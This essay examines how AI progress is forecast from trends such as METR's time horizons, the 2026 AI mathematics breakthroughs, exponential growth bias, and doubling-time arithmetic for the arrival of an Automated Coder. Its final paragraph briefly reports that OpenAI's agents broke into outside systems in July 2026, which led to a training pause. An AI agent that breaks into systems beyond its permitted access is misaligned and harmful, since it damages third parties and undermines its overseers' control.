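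One possible answer is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so work that would take twice the hours might be worth twice as much. Lewis takes this seriously and thinks economic measures are the least bad available, but points out that completing an eight-hour task is not the same as doing a day's work. The Epoch index has a similar problem, because its equal steps depend on an assumed curve that converts test scores into ability. The Epoch index and METR's measure both show faster progress from 2024, but they don't independently confirm each other. METR's suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and because a long task is a chain of steps, a small gain per step changes the score on it more. Progress at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up when it reached the longer tasks. Lewis calls the evidence for this suggestive but "far from conclusive".

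Changing the scale cannot change who is ahead. The computer draws level with the grandmaster on the same day whether we plot ratings or odds, and the number of horses on farms does not depend on how anybody measures engines. But the scale does affect whether the approach looks gradual and what we predict by extending a straight line through the past points. So whether a change was sudden has a clear answer for jobs, games and horses, but often not for ability.

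In METR's tasks, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Once an AI whose ability rises steadily reaches that range, it will pass most of it almost at once, so its time horizon will jump without a jump in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled result matched METR's trend almost exactly. But METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. The horizon would jump again if difficulty levelled off, and stall if it rose steeply.

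### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest recent case of overtaking is in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge in February 2026 that gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research-level problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra followed in July. In September came a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

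On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It counts 63% of them as fully solved, and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

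djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that the event has no precedent in the history of science. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have historically had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, only about one in 300 should fall in any six months.

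Few mathematicians expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. A fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing people, but Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would very soon be better than professional mathematicians at their work. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academics.

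Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, among the most respected living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, said he "did not see this coming at all", according to The Standard's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle*.

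A count of solved problems can't show whether the underlying ability jumped or rose steadily past a level where many problems happened to lie, because a problem doesn't count until its proof is complete. Chess results similarly hid the computer's progress in the years when it lost every game. The proofs came in roughly the order that steady improvement would produce, from school contests to research exercises to famous conjectures. Even the Riemann hypothesis had steps leading up to it. The Standard mentions that in August an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing related result, and OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone.

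Some of the abruptness also comes from how companies work and publish. OpenAI's agents took several weeks to produce the October results, which reached the public in a day. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing that a subscriber to OpenAI's top plan can use, so once a model was good enough, OpenAI could give it about 4,000 problems. Lean removed another delay by letting a computer check a proof before any person understands it. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in his own proof, so in effect he skipped the step that dynomight expected to limit the speed.

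Mathematicians also took up AI quickly, but this is better evidence of when it became useful to them than of how fast it improved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, though only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure.

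Some evidence points the other way. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". He found many familiar ideas in the October proof, but at first glance the November one looked completely different to him. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples, which contradicts the common suspicion that AI had merely become good at searching for them.

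I tentatively guess that the climb is steep but fairly continuous. One way to test this would be to give successive models the same open problems and the same computing budget, then compare their success rates. OpenAI's list of about 4,000 problems would work, but the company has not released data on which problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

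## How people misjudge exponential growth

Suppose an index of air pollution reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each reading is about 2.7 times the one before, so if nothing interferes, the index will reach roughly 22,000 five years later. Adding the latest increase, 93, every year would give only 613. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked volunteers to extend series like this one, and most of the answers were far too low.

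This error is called exponential growth bias. The economists Stango and Zinman define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, which quotes their definition, notes that even people with an advanced mathematical education have this bias.

### How much of the growth people ignore

Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a simple model to the answers, which Timmers and Wagenaar set out in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true series multiplies by g at each step, people answer as though it multiplied by

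perceived factor = w × g^β

The exponent β is the share of the growth that people take into account, and w is their general willingness to name large numbers. Both equal 1 for an accurate person. For most volunteers, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With w at 1, they would predict a pollution index of about 400 from the numbers and 180 from the graph, when the correct answer is 22,000. Volunteers differed mostly in w. The more accurate ones were more willing to name large numbers, but they took hardly any more of the growth into account.

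Stango and Zinman's version fixes w at 1, so that a person with a β of 0.2 in effect counts only one year in five. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, use a different formula, in which people compound part of the interest and treat the rest as simple interest. At a constant rate i, such a person expects one dollar to become this much after T years:

perceived value = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

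Someone with an α of 1 estimates exponential growth correctly, and someone with an α of 0 treats it as linear. The table applies the formula to $100 growing at 10% a year.

| α | Expected balance after 30 years | Expected wait until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | $1,745 | 24 years |
| 0.65 | $766 | 35 years |
| 0.5 | $582 | 42 years |
| 0 | $400 | 90 years |

The average α among Levy and Tasoff's students was 0.65. Over 30 years, someone with that α would miss almost three-quarters of what compounding adds, rather than the one-third a reader might expect.

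The errors in the two columns also change differently over longer periods. If the target is $10,000, the true wait is 48 years and the person with an α of 0.65 expects 73, which is still about one and a half times as long. But that person's guess for the balance in year 48 is less than a quarter of the actual balance, and the guesses for later years fall even further short. So even if people misjudge dates and levels for the same reason, the error in the date should be much smaller.

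Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in household finances, using US consumer surveys from 1977 and 1983. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, households that made larger errors on a question about interest rates had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and owned less. In a later representative US sample, about a third of people treated compound interest as simple interest. People without the bias reached retirement age with about 40% more savings than this group, all else equal. These are correlations, and people who misjudge interest may also manage money badly for other reasons.

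Levy and Tasoff studied why people with the bias don't pay for help. They gave 96 students 32 questions about growing assets, banned calculators, and paid up to $25 for accuracy on one question drawn at random. Students who worked unaided earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. About 86% were overconfident by this measure, and the most biased students tended to be the most overconfident.

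A spreadsheet did not help much either. The 36 students in the analysis who received one had been willing to pay $4.59 for it, but they earned only 14 cents more than the rest, a difference indistinguishable from chance. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* points out that a calculator solves arithmetic problems but can't help someone who has misunderstood the process or doesn't know what to type in.

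### Guessing a level and guessing a date

Most of these questions are about how much there will be at a given time. People do considerably better at estimating when something will reach a given level, which is what an AI timeline requires.

Timmers and Wagenaar found an early hint of this. They suspected that people would judge growth better if they saw it as a shrinking number, such as land per person instead of population. They showed 35 students in Utrecht falling series for 1971 to 1975. Half the students guessed the value in 1980, and the rest guessed the year in which the series would reach a certain value. Falling numbers alone raised the typical β from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.65. The students who guessed years did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and about three-quarters of their guesses were no later than 1982.

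In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities during the first wave of COVID-19 to consider a country with 974 infections. They described the same growth either as a percentage or as a doubling time, and asked either for the number of cases after 30 days or for the time until a million cases.

| Growth as described | Question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
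|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | about 1 million |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 42% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 21% | 30 | 30 |

The students' answers in the different rows don't fit a single wrong growth curve. Going from 974 cases to 15,000 in 30 days means doubling every 7.6 days, and at that pace cases would reach a million in 76 days. But the students who were given the same percentage and asked when cases would reach a million said 30 days. The bias seems to depend on the question at least as much as on any fixed belief about how fast things grow.

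One might suspect that "a month" is simply what people say when they have no idea. But Schonger and Sele also asked about slower growth, at 9% a day or one doubling every eight days, where the right answer was 80 days. The medians were 90 and 80. (The advantage of dates was smaller here. With growth given as a percentage, 54% put the date too late and 65% put the number of cases too low.)

People who use exponential growth bias to explain late AI timelines are partly relying on a result about a different question, though some evidence supports them. In a second experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students graphs with one rising and one falling curve, drawn so that both would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. In 67% of the judgments, students thought the curve that was already steep and would flatten out would get there before the one that had yet to steepen. The effect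 was large for strongly bent curves and absent for gently bent ones. The Swiss students were also told the growth rate, whereas someone watching AI has to work it out, often from a graph.

### What makes the error smaller

Describing growth by its doubling time is the best-supported remedy. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, suggest converting percentages into doubling times before thinking about a problem. Knowing about the bias helps much less. Most of the students asked to guess the number of cases at the faster growth rate guessed too low. Yet when asked at the end, 83% of the students given a percentage and 91% of those given a doubling time said that most of the other students' answers were too low.

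The students did even worse when asked about a change in the growth rate. Hand-washing and social distancing would have slowed the imaginary epidemic from 26% a day to 9% and prevented about 985,000 cases in a month. The median student given percentages estimated 8,600. Asked how much time the measures would gain, the median student answered 60 days when given percentages and 50 days, the correct answer, when given doubling times.

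People underestimate exponential growth even when the example is familiar. Wagenaar and Timmers (1979) found this with duckweed spreading over a pond, much like the lily in the riddle. More data doesn't help either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they showed 128 students in Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Guesses were about three times as high after three numbers (3, 20, 148) as after seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They explain that people look at the differences between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when there are more figures. If this carries over to AI, someone who tries every new model may be less impressed by the trend than someone who checks in once a year, though this is speculation that would be easy to test.

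Studies have found mixed results from breaking a forecast into steps. Wagenaar and Timmers report that extrapolating year by year had not helped in earlier work, because people applied the same low growth factor at every step. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that steps did help. They told Americans in March 2020 how many infections the country had and that the number doubled every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. People who first guessed at three-day intervals gave final figures 173% higher than people who guessed in one go. The steps probably helped because they matched the doubling time people had been told, so each step only required multiplying by two. In the older experiments, people had to estimate the growth factor themselves, and taking smaller steps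 did not correct a low estimate.

Lammers and colleagues also found that a three-sentence warning partly reduced the error. Other attempts at teaching have had mixed results, and some have had almost no effect. For *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated a March 2020 American experiment with German students in November 2020. Even after eight months of epidemic curves in the news, the students showed a similarly strong bias, which one simple educational intervention reduced. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants with more mathematical education did no better before training but learned more from it.

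How badly people misjudge exponential growth depends partly on how the data are shown. In an online experiment in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020), showing past case counts as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. A logarithmic scale ought to help too, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and they extended linear ones precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues), people estimated epidemic growth much more accurately from logarithmic charts than from ordinary ones.

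Logarithmic charts can mislead too, because a reader who misses the labels sees steady, undramatic progress. On the logarithmic chart of METR's time horizons, GPT-5 sits not far below Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was four times as long. The line also looks as though it could continue forever, but its straightness so far doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Does the bias explain surprise at AI?

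The best-known version of the claim is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo. The "again" refers to COVID-19, when, Schrittwieser recalled, politicians and journalists went on treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility for weeks after the case numbers had made it obvious. He thought people were making the same mistake with AI when they noticed that a model still made programming errors and concluded that it would never do the job properly or that progress had stalled. He pointed instead to METR's time horizons and a similar trend in OpenAI's tests of professional tasks, and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, although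 a time horizon isn't quite the same as hours of independent work.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post, credits the same comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill. While COVID-19 was still mostly in Wuhan, many people in the effective altruism movement extended the exponential curve and predicted that the virus would infect millions. The post contrasts their prediction with news coverage that described 300 cases outside China as too few for alarm. If those 300 cases had doubled every three days, they would have become a million in five weeks.

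The post itself shows how easy it is to make mistakes with exponential growth. It says that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, then rounds this to twice a year and arrives at a millionfold increase in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give an increase of about 145,000 times over the same period.

The comparison with COVID-19 shows that something small today need not stay small, but it gives less reason to expect AI's growth to continue. A virus spreads by a known mechanism, in which each patient infects several others until people change their behaviour or become immune. AI progress depends on companies continuing to find money, chips and ideas, and the post concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19. The example is also somewhat selective, since SARS grew exponentially in early 2003 too but ended at around 8,000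 cases.

Even for COVID-19, bad arithmetic was probably not the whole explanation. In their first study, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess case numbers for the previous five days, and on average people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals. Politics seems unlikely to affect how well people understand compounding, so it is more plausible that some conservatives had heard from people they trusted that the virus was under control. And since the question was about the past, the answers partly depended on how closely people had followed the news.

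Exponential growth bias is a weaker explanation for late forecasts by professionals. They understand compounding, have calculators and time, and can see the trend on METR's logarithmic chart as a doubling time, which is roughly the format that the experiments support. People who have studied that chart still disagree, whereas they should mostly agree if the bias were the main cause of late forecasts.

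AI forecasters disagree about whether the growth will continue, a question the experiments deliberately removed. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", and Schonger and Sele stated the growth rate. Nobody can give an AI forecaster that assurance. Doubting that a trend will last is often sensible, and Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes have a limited capacity, so a curve with a ceiling may describe the long run better. A forecaster who wrongly expects a slowdown has made a mistake about AI, and a better understanding of compound growth would not have prevented it.

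I don't think this exempts professionals entirely, because the bias can also make them doubt their own calculations. A forecaster calculates an answer that seems absurd and decides that the trend must be about to break. The answer may seem absurd because of the same intuition that leads people to guess 400 when the answer is 22,000. One commenter under the blog post described looking at projections of AI spending in early 2022: "I believed the graphs, but didn't really *feel* the graphs." People in that position can know the doubling time and still not plan for it.

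You can't tell from a late date alone which mistake produced it. Between August 2025 and February 2026, METR's figures rose from about 3 hours to about 12. Suppose somebody looked at them in February and forecast that AI would handle a month of human work, about 167 hours, in late 2034. They might have added nine hours every six months, which would be exponential growth bias, or they might have understood exponentials and expected the doubling time to lengthen from around four months to an average of 27. To find out which, you would have to ask the forecaster for a doubling time as well as a date.

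## Calculating a date from a trend, and how wrong it can be

In the lily example, changing the doubling time moved the date more than changing the size of the pond did. AI forecasters have to estimate the equivalents of both, as well as the present level.

### Cheap errors and expensive ones

Suppose AI's time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, and the threshold is a work-year of 2,000 hours. The gap is fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings, so the wait is 23 months. If the right threshold is ten work-years, the wait becomes 36 months. Underestimating the threshold tenfold, or overestimating the present level tenfold, adds 3.3 doubling times to the wait. That is 13 months in this case, however long the original wait was.

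If the horizon doubles every eight months instead of four, reaching the threshold takes 45 months instead of 23. Raising the threshold fiftyfold, to fifty work-years, would cause the same delay. A doubling time twice as long has the same effect as squaring the gap, so a thousandfold gap takes as long to close as a millionfold gap would have taken at the original doubling time.

Raising the threshold by 10% delays the date by about a seventh of a doubling time, however far off that date is. A doubling time that is 10% longer delays it by a tenth of the remaining wait, which is the longer delay if at least 1.4 doublings remain. A small error in the present level therefore matters more than a similar error in the rate when the threshold is close, but less when it is ten doublings away.

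When growth is fast, an error in the threshold also shifts the forecast date less. A tenfold error shifts it by a year if the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, but by 33 years if it doubles every ten years. Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning in March 2025, when they argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival dates would move by only about two years.

### A date from three numbers

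In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a forecasting model that anyone can check by hand. It estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that the leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Its three inputs are the uplift that AI gives those engineers today, the time that uplift takes to double, and the uplift an Automated Coder would give. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, five months and 20, respectively.

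The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Between an uplift of 2 and one of 20, this excess grows from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
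| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.89 | 44 months | April 2030 |

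The present uplift of 1.04 moves the date most. Errors in the starting level usually shift the date only a little, but here the calculation subtracts 1 from the uplift first. An uplift of 1.04 is about half an uplift of 2, but its excess over 1 is 25 times smaller (0.04 instead of 1), which adds 4.6 doublings. When AI barely helps, even a careful measurement leaves the date very uncertain. If a study put the uplift between 1.01 and 1.07, the two ends would be 2.8 doublings apart, which is a difference of 14 months in the date.

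Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It comes from a METR study, published in February 2026, that found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Other estimates were higher. In an internal survey in April, estimates from Anthropic's staff averaged 4, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

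The doubling time has weaker support, even though the whole wait is proportional to it. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in use at the end of the period, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that growth was slower.

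Anthropic's employees probably overrate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues answer that this would not affect the doubling time unless the bias had been growing. That is right if employees inflate the excess (the uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. But if they inflate the uplift itself by a constant 20%, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.33, and the excess grew 56-fold instead of twelvefold. Growth would then have started lower and been faster than the survey figures show.

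Errors in several inputs can add up, even when none of the inputs is absurd. With a present uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2027. With a present uplift of 1.2, a doubling time of seven months and a target of 32, it arrives in November 2030.

The group still prefers uplift to time horizons, mainly because it has a better idea of where to set the uplift threshold. Raising the target uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The drawback is that the doubling time is less certain. The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three gave similar dates. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if the forecasts were independent, since each method only sets one quantity inside the same larger model.

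### Why forecasts have a long late tail

Real trends don't keep perfect time. A company may release a disappointing model, or find a training method that puts it half a year ahead. To allow for this, measure the level in doublings, so that steady exponential growth is a climb at a constant speed of μ doublings a year. Then add random shocks of size σ, meaning that after one year the level is typically about σ doublings above or below the trend. If the threshold is *a* doublings away, the time until the level first reaches it has

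mean = a ÷ μ

variance = aσ² ÷ μ³

The mean crossing time is distance divided by speed, or a ÷ μ years. The variance measures how widely the crossing times spread around that mean. Over a ÷ μ years, the shocks add a variance of σ² × a ÷ μ to the level. Making up one lost doubling takes 1 ÷ μ years, so dividing that variance by μ² converts it into a variance in time.

Slow trends are much harder to date because the variance of the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the speed. Suppose six doublings remain and σ is 1. At three doublings a year, the mean wait is two years, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of just under six months. At half that speed, the mean wait doubles to four years and the standard deviation nearly triples to 16 months.

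The possible dates also stretch further on the late side. In the slower example, there is a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within 2.5 years, a 50% chance within 3.8 and a 90% chance within 5.8. The crossing can't happen before today, but there is no limit on how late it can be. A trend that falls behind also takes longer to reach the threshold, which leaves more time for further setbacks.

Uncertainty about the speed of growth lengthens the late tail of the forecast far more. Suppose a forecaster expects three doublings a year but thinks 1.5 and 4.5 are equally plausible alternatives. Six doublings would take two years at the expected speed, 16 months at the higher one and four years at the lower one. The same error in speed therefore moves the date eight months earlier or 24 months later. If the speed might fall close to zero, the wait has no upper limit.

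In his own forecast from August 2026, Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The first two dates are about two and a half years apart, and the last two are almost 41 years apart. In a forecast with such a long tail of late dates, the most likely date is usually earlier than the median, and the average is later, sometimes by decades. Two people can therefore quote quite different dates from the same forecast.

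### How fast the time horizon doubles

In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months. Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident only that the horizon doubled one to four times a year, or once every three to twelve months. Progress since 2024 looked faster to them, but this was based on only six models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. The new horizons were generally within the old confidence intervals, but the horizon now appeared to double about every four months among recent models. By November the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reported on the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

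These numbers are consistent, because the seven-month doubling time is an average over about six years and the shorter figures describe the recent part of that period. A forecaster has to choose which period's trend to extend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, illustrates how much this choice matters. At the start of 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after making forecasts for the year, the author found them much too conservative. Doubling every four months would give 40 hours by the end of the year, and Faisal puts the November level at about a work week.

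The horizon of any one model is far less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months at four months per doubling. The interval Lee reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly wider, at 3.7 doublings.

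A doubling time can still be accurate despite this uncertainty because it depends on ratios. If every horizon is three times too long, each is still twice the one before it. ErnestScribbler found this pattern when reanalysing the human timings.

An error that affects some models more than others changes the slope of the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake and reports that correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If a trend has six doublings in two years, and the correction lowers the last model's horizon by 20% but leaves the first model's unchanged, the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2. METR warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solve more of its tasks.

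### Could the doubling time be wrong too?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the errors are uneven on a much larger scale. METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional network. It paid these people by the hour and offered bonuses for speed, but one of the bonuses went only to the fastest person on each task. The people attempting the tasks often lacked experience with the kind of task they were given. On some problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people hired to provide timings.

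If every timing were inflated by the same factor, somewhere from 5 to 18, the dates would be delayed by only 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at the recent rate. Witkin thinks the inflation is worse on long tasks, because expertise can save days on a long task but only seconds on a very short one. If so, the true horizons have grown more slowly than METR's chart shows. METR's confidence intervals would not reflect this, because METR computes them by repeatedly resampling the tasks while keeping the human timings fixed.

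METR's own figures put a rough limit on how much this could matter. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 180, which means it doubled every 4.7 months. If GPT-4's figure is right but the newest is five times too high, the doubling time is 6.8 months. If the newest is 18 times too high, the doubling time is 10.5 months.

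So Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark supports no meaningful conclusions, since a tenfold rise would remain even in this bad case. But a doubling time of 10.5 months instead of 4.7 would more than double every wait calculated from the chart. ErnestScribbler's checks make an error that large less likely, but they rework the existing timings, so they can't show how fast a larger group of specialists would have been.

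Even if past horizons were measured perfectly, future ones would still be uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's figures. The models matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. For example, the doubling time might keep shrinking, or growth might slow, and a few years of data aren't enough to show which will happen.

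### From a month of work to a century of it

The next table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach longer tasks if it is 40 hours (one work week) in November 2026. The doubling times are METR's latest estimate, its first estimate, and the slowest rate that Kwa and colleagues considered likely.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
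| One work-month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| One work-year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 | late 2035 |
| A hundred work-years | 12.3 | mid-2030 | early 2034 | early 2039 |

At the latest rate, each tenfold increase in the amount of work AI must manage delays the date by twelve months, so requiring a century of work instead of a month delays it by only three years. The choice of doubling time has a larger effect on the date for a century of work, moving it by more than eight years. It matters least for a month of work, where the slowest rate delays the date by about a year and a half.

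These dates assume that hours of human work remain a sensible scale for tasks far longer than those METR has timed. METR's newest suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal describes the times people would need for them as estimates.

### Naam's objection

The table's starting point is also open to dispute. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI agents doing research inside the companies. At 80% success, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. METR-style horizons, estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. By this measure, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more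 than 100 times too high.

Some of this gap probably comes from which people were timed. Naam notes that METR expected specialists to be up to ten times faster than the people it timed, and inside OpenAI the natural comparison is with a specialist. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about three and four times. The rest may arise because real work is messier, or because it is harder to judge whether an agent has succeeded at it.

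Naam grants that if growth continues, even a 100-fold gap would close in only seven doublings, or about two years at METR's latest rate. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI would close in a year and a half. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own data allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long. At a success rate of 23%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

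To get actual horizons, one can fit the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Rough 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
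| Rough 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth inside OpenAI looks somewhat slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time, but comparable. At 80%, the level Naam chose, it looks very slow, because success rose a great deal on long tasks. That flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so the point where it crosses 80% hardly moved.

The 80% row is less trustworthy because it extends a curve from two points to tasks about ten times shorter than those at either point. Bad requests could also explain why the 80% horizon is so short. If 15% of what researchers ask for is impossible or too vague to get right, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, and the 80% horizon will stay short until agents do nearly everything else correctly. Whatever the cause, the 80% horizon still matters to an employer who needs reliable work.

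The tasks also changed during the year. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would make the agents appear to improve faster than they did. They may also have handed over harder work as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. It used an AI classifier to judge success and estimated how long each task would take a person, so both measures are less reliable than METR's measurements on timed tasks. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

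Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate, and June to October 2026 was an unusual one at OpenAI. After its agents broke into outside systems in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It then restricted work on its strongest model. The pause and the restrictions are unlikely to recur and may have slowed the improvement, though nobody has shown that they did.

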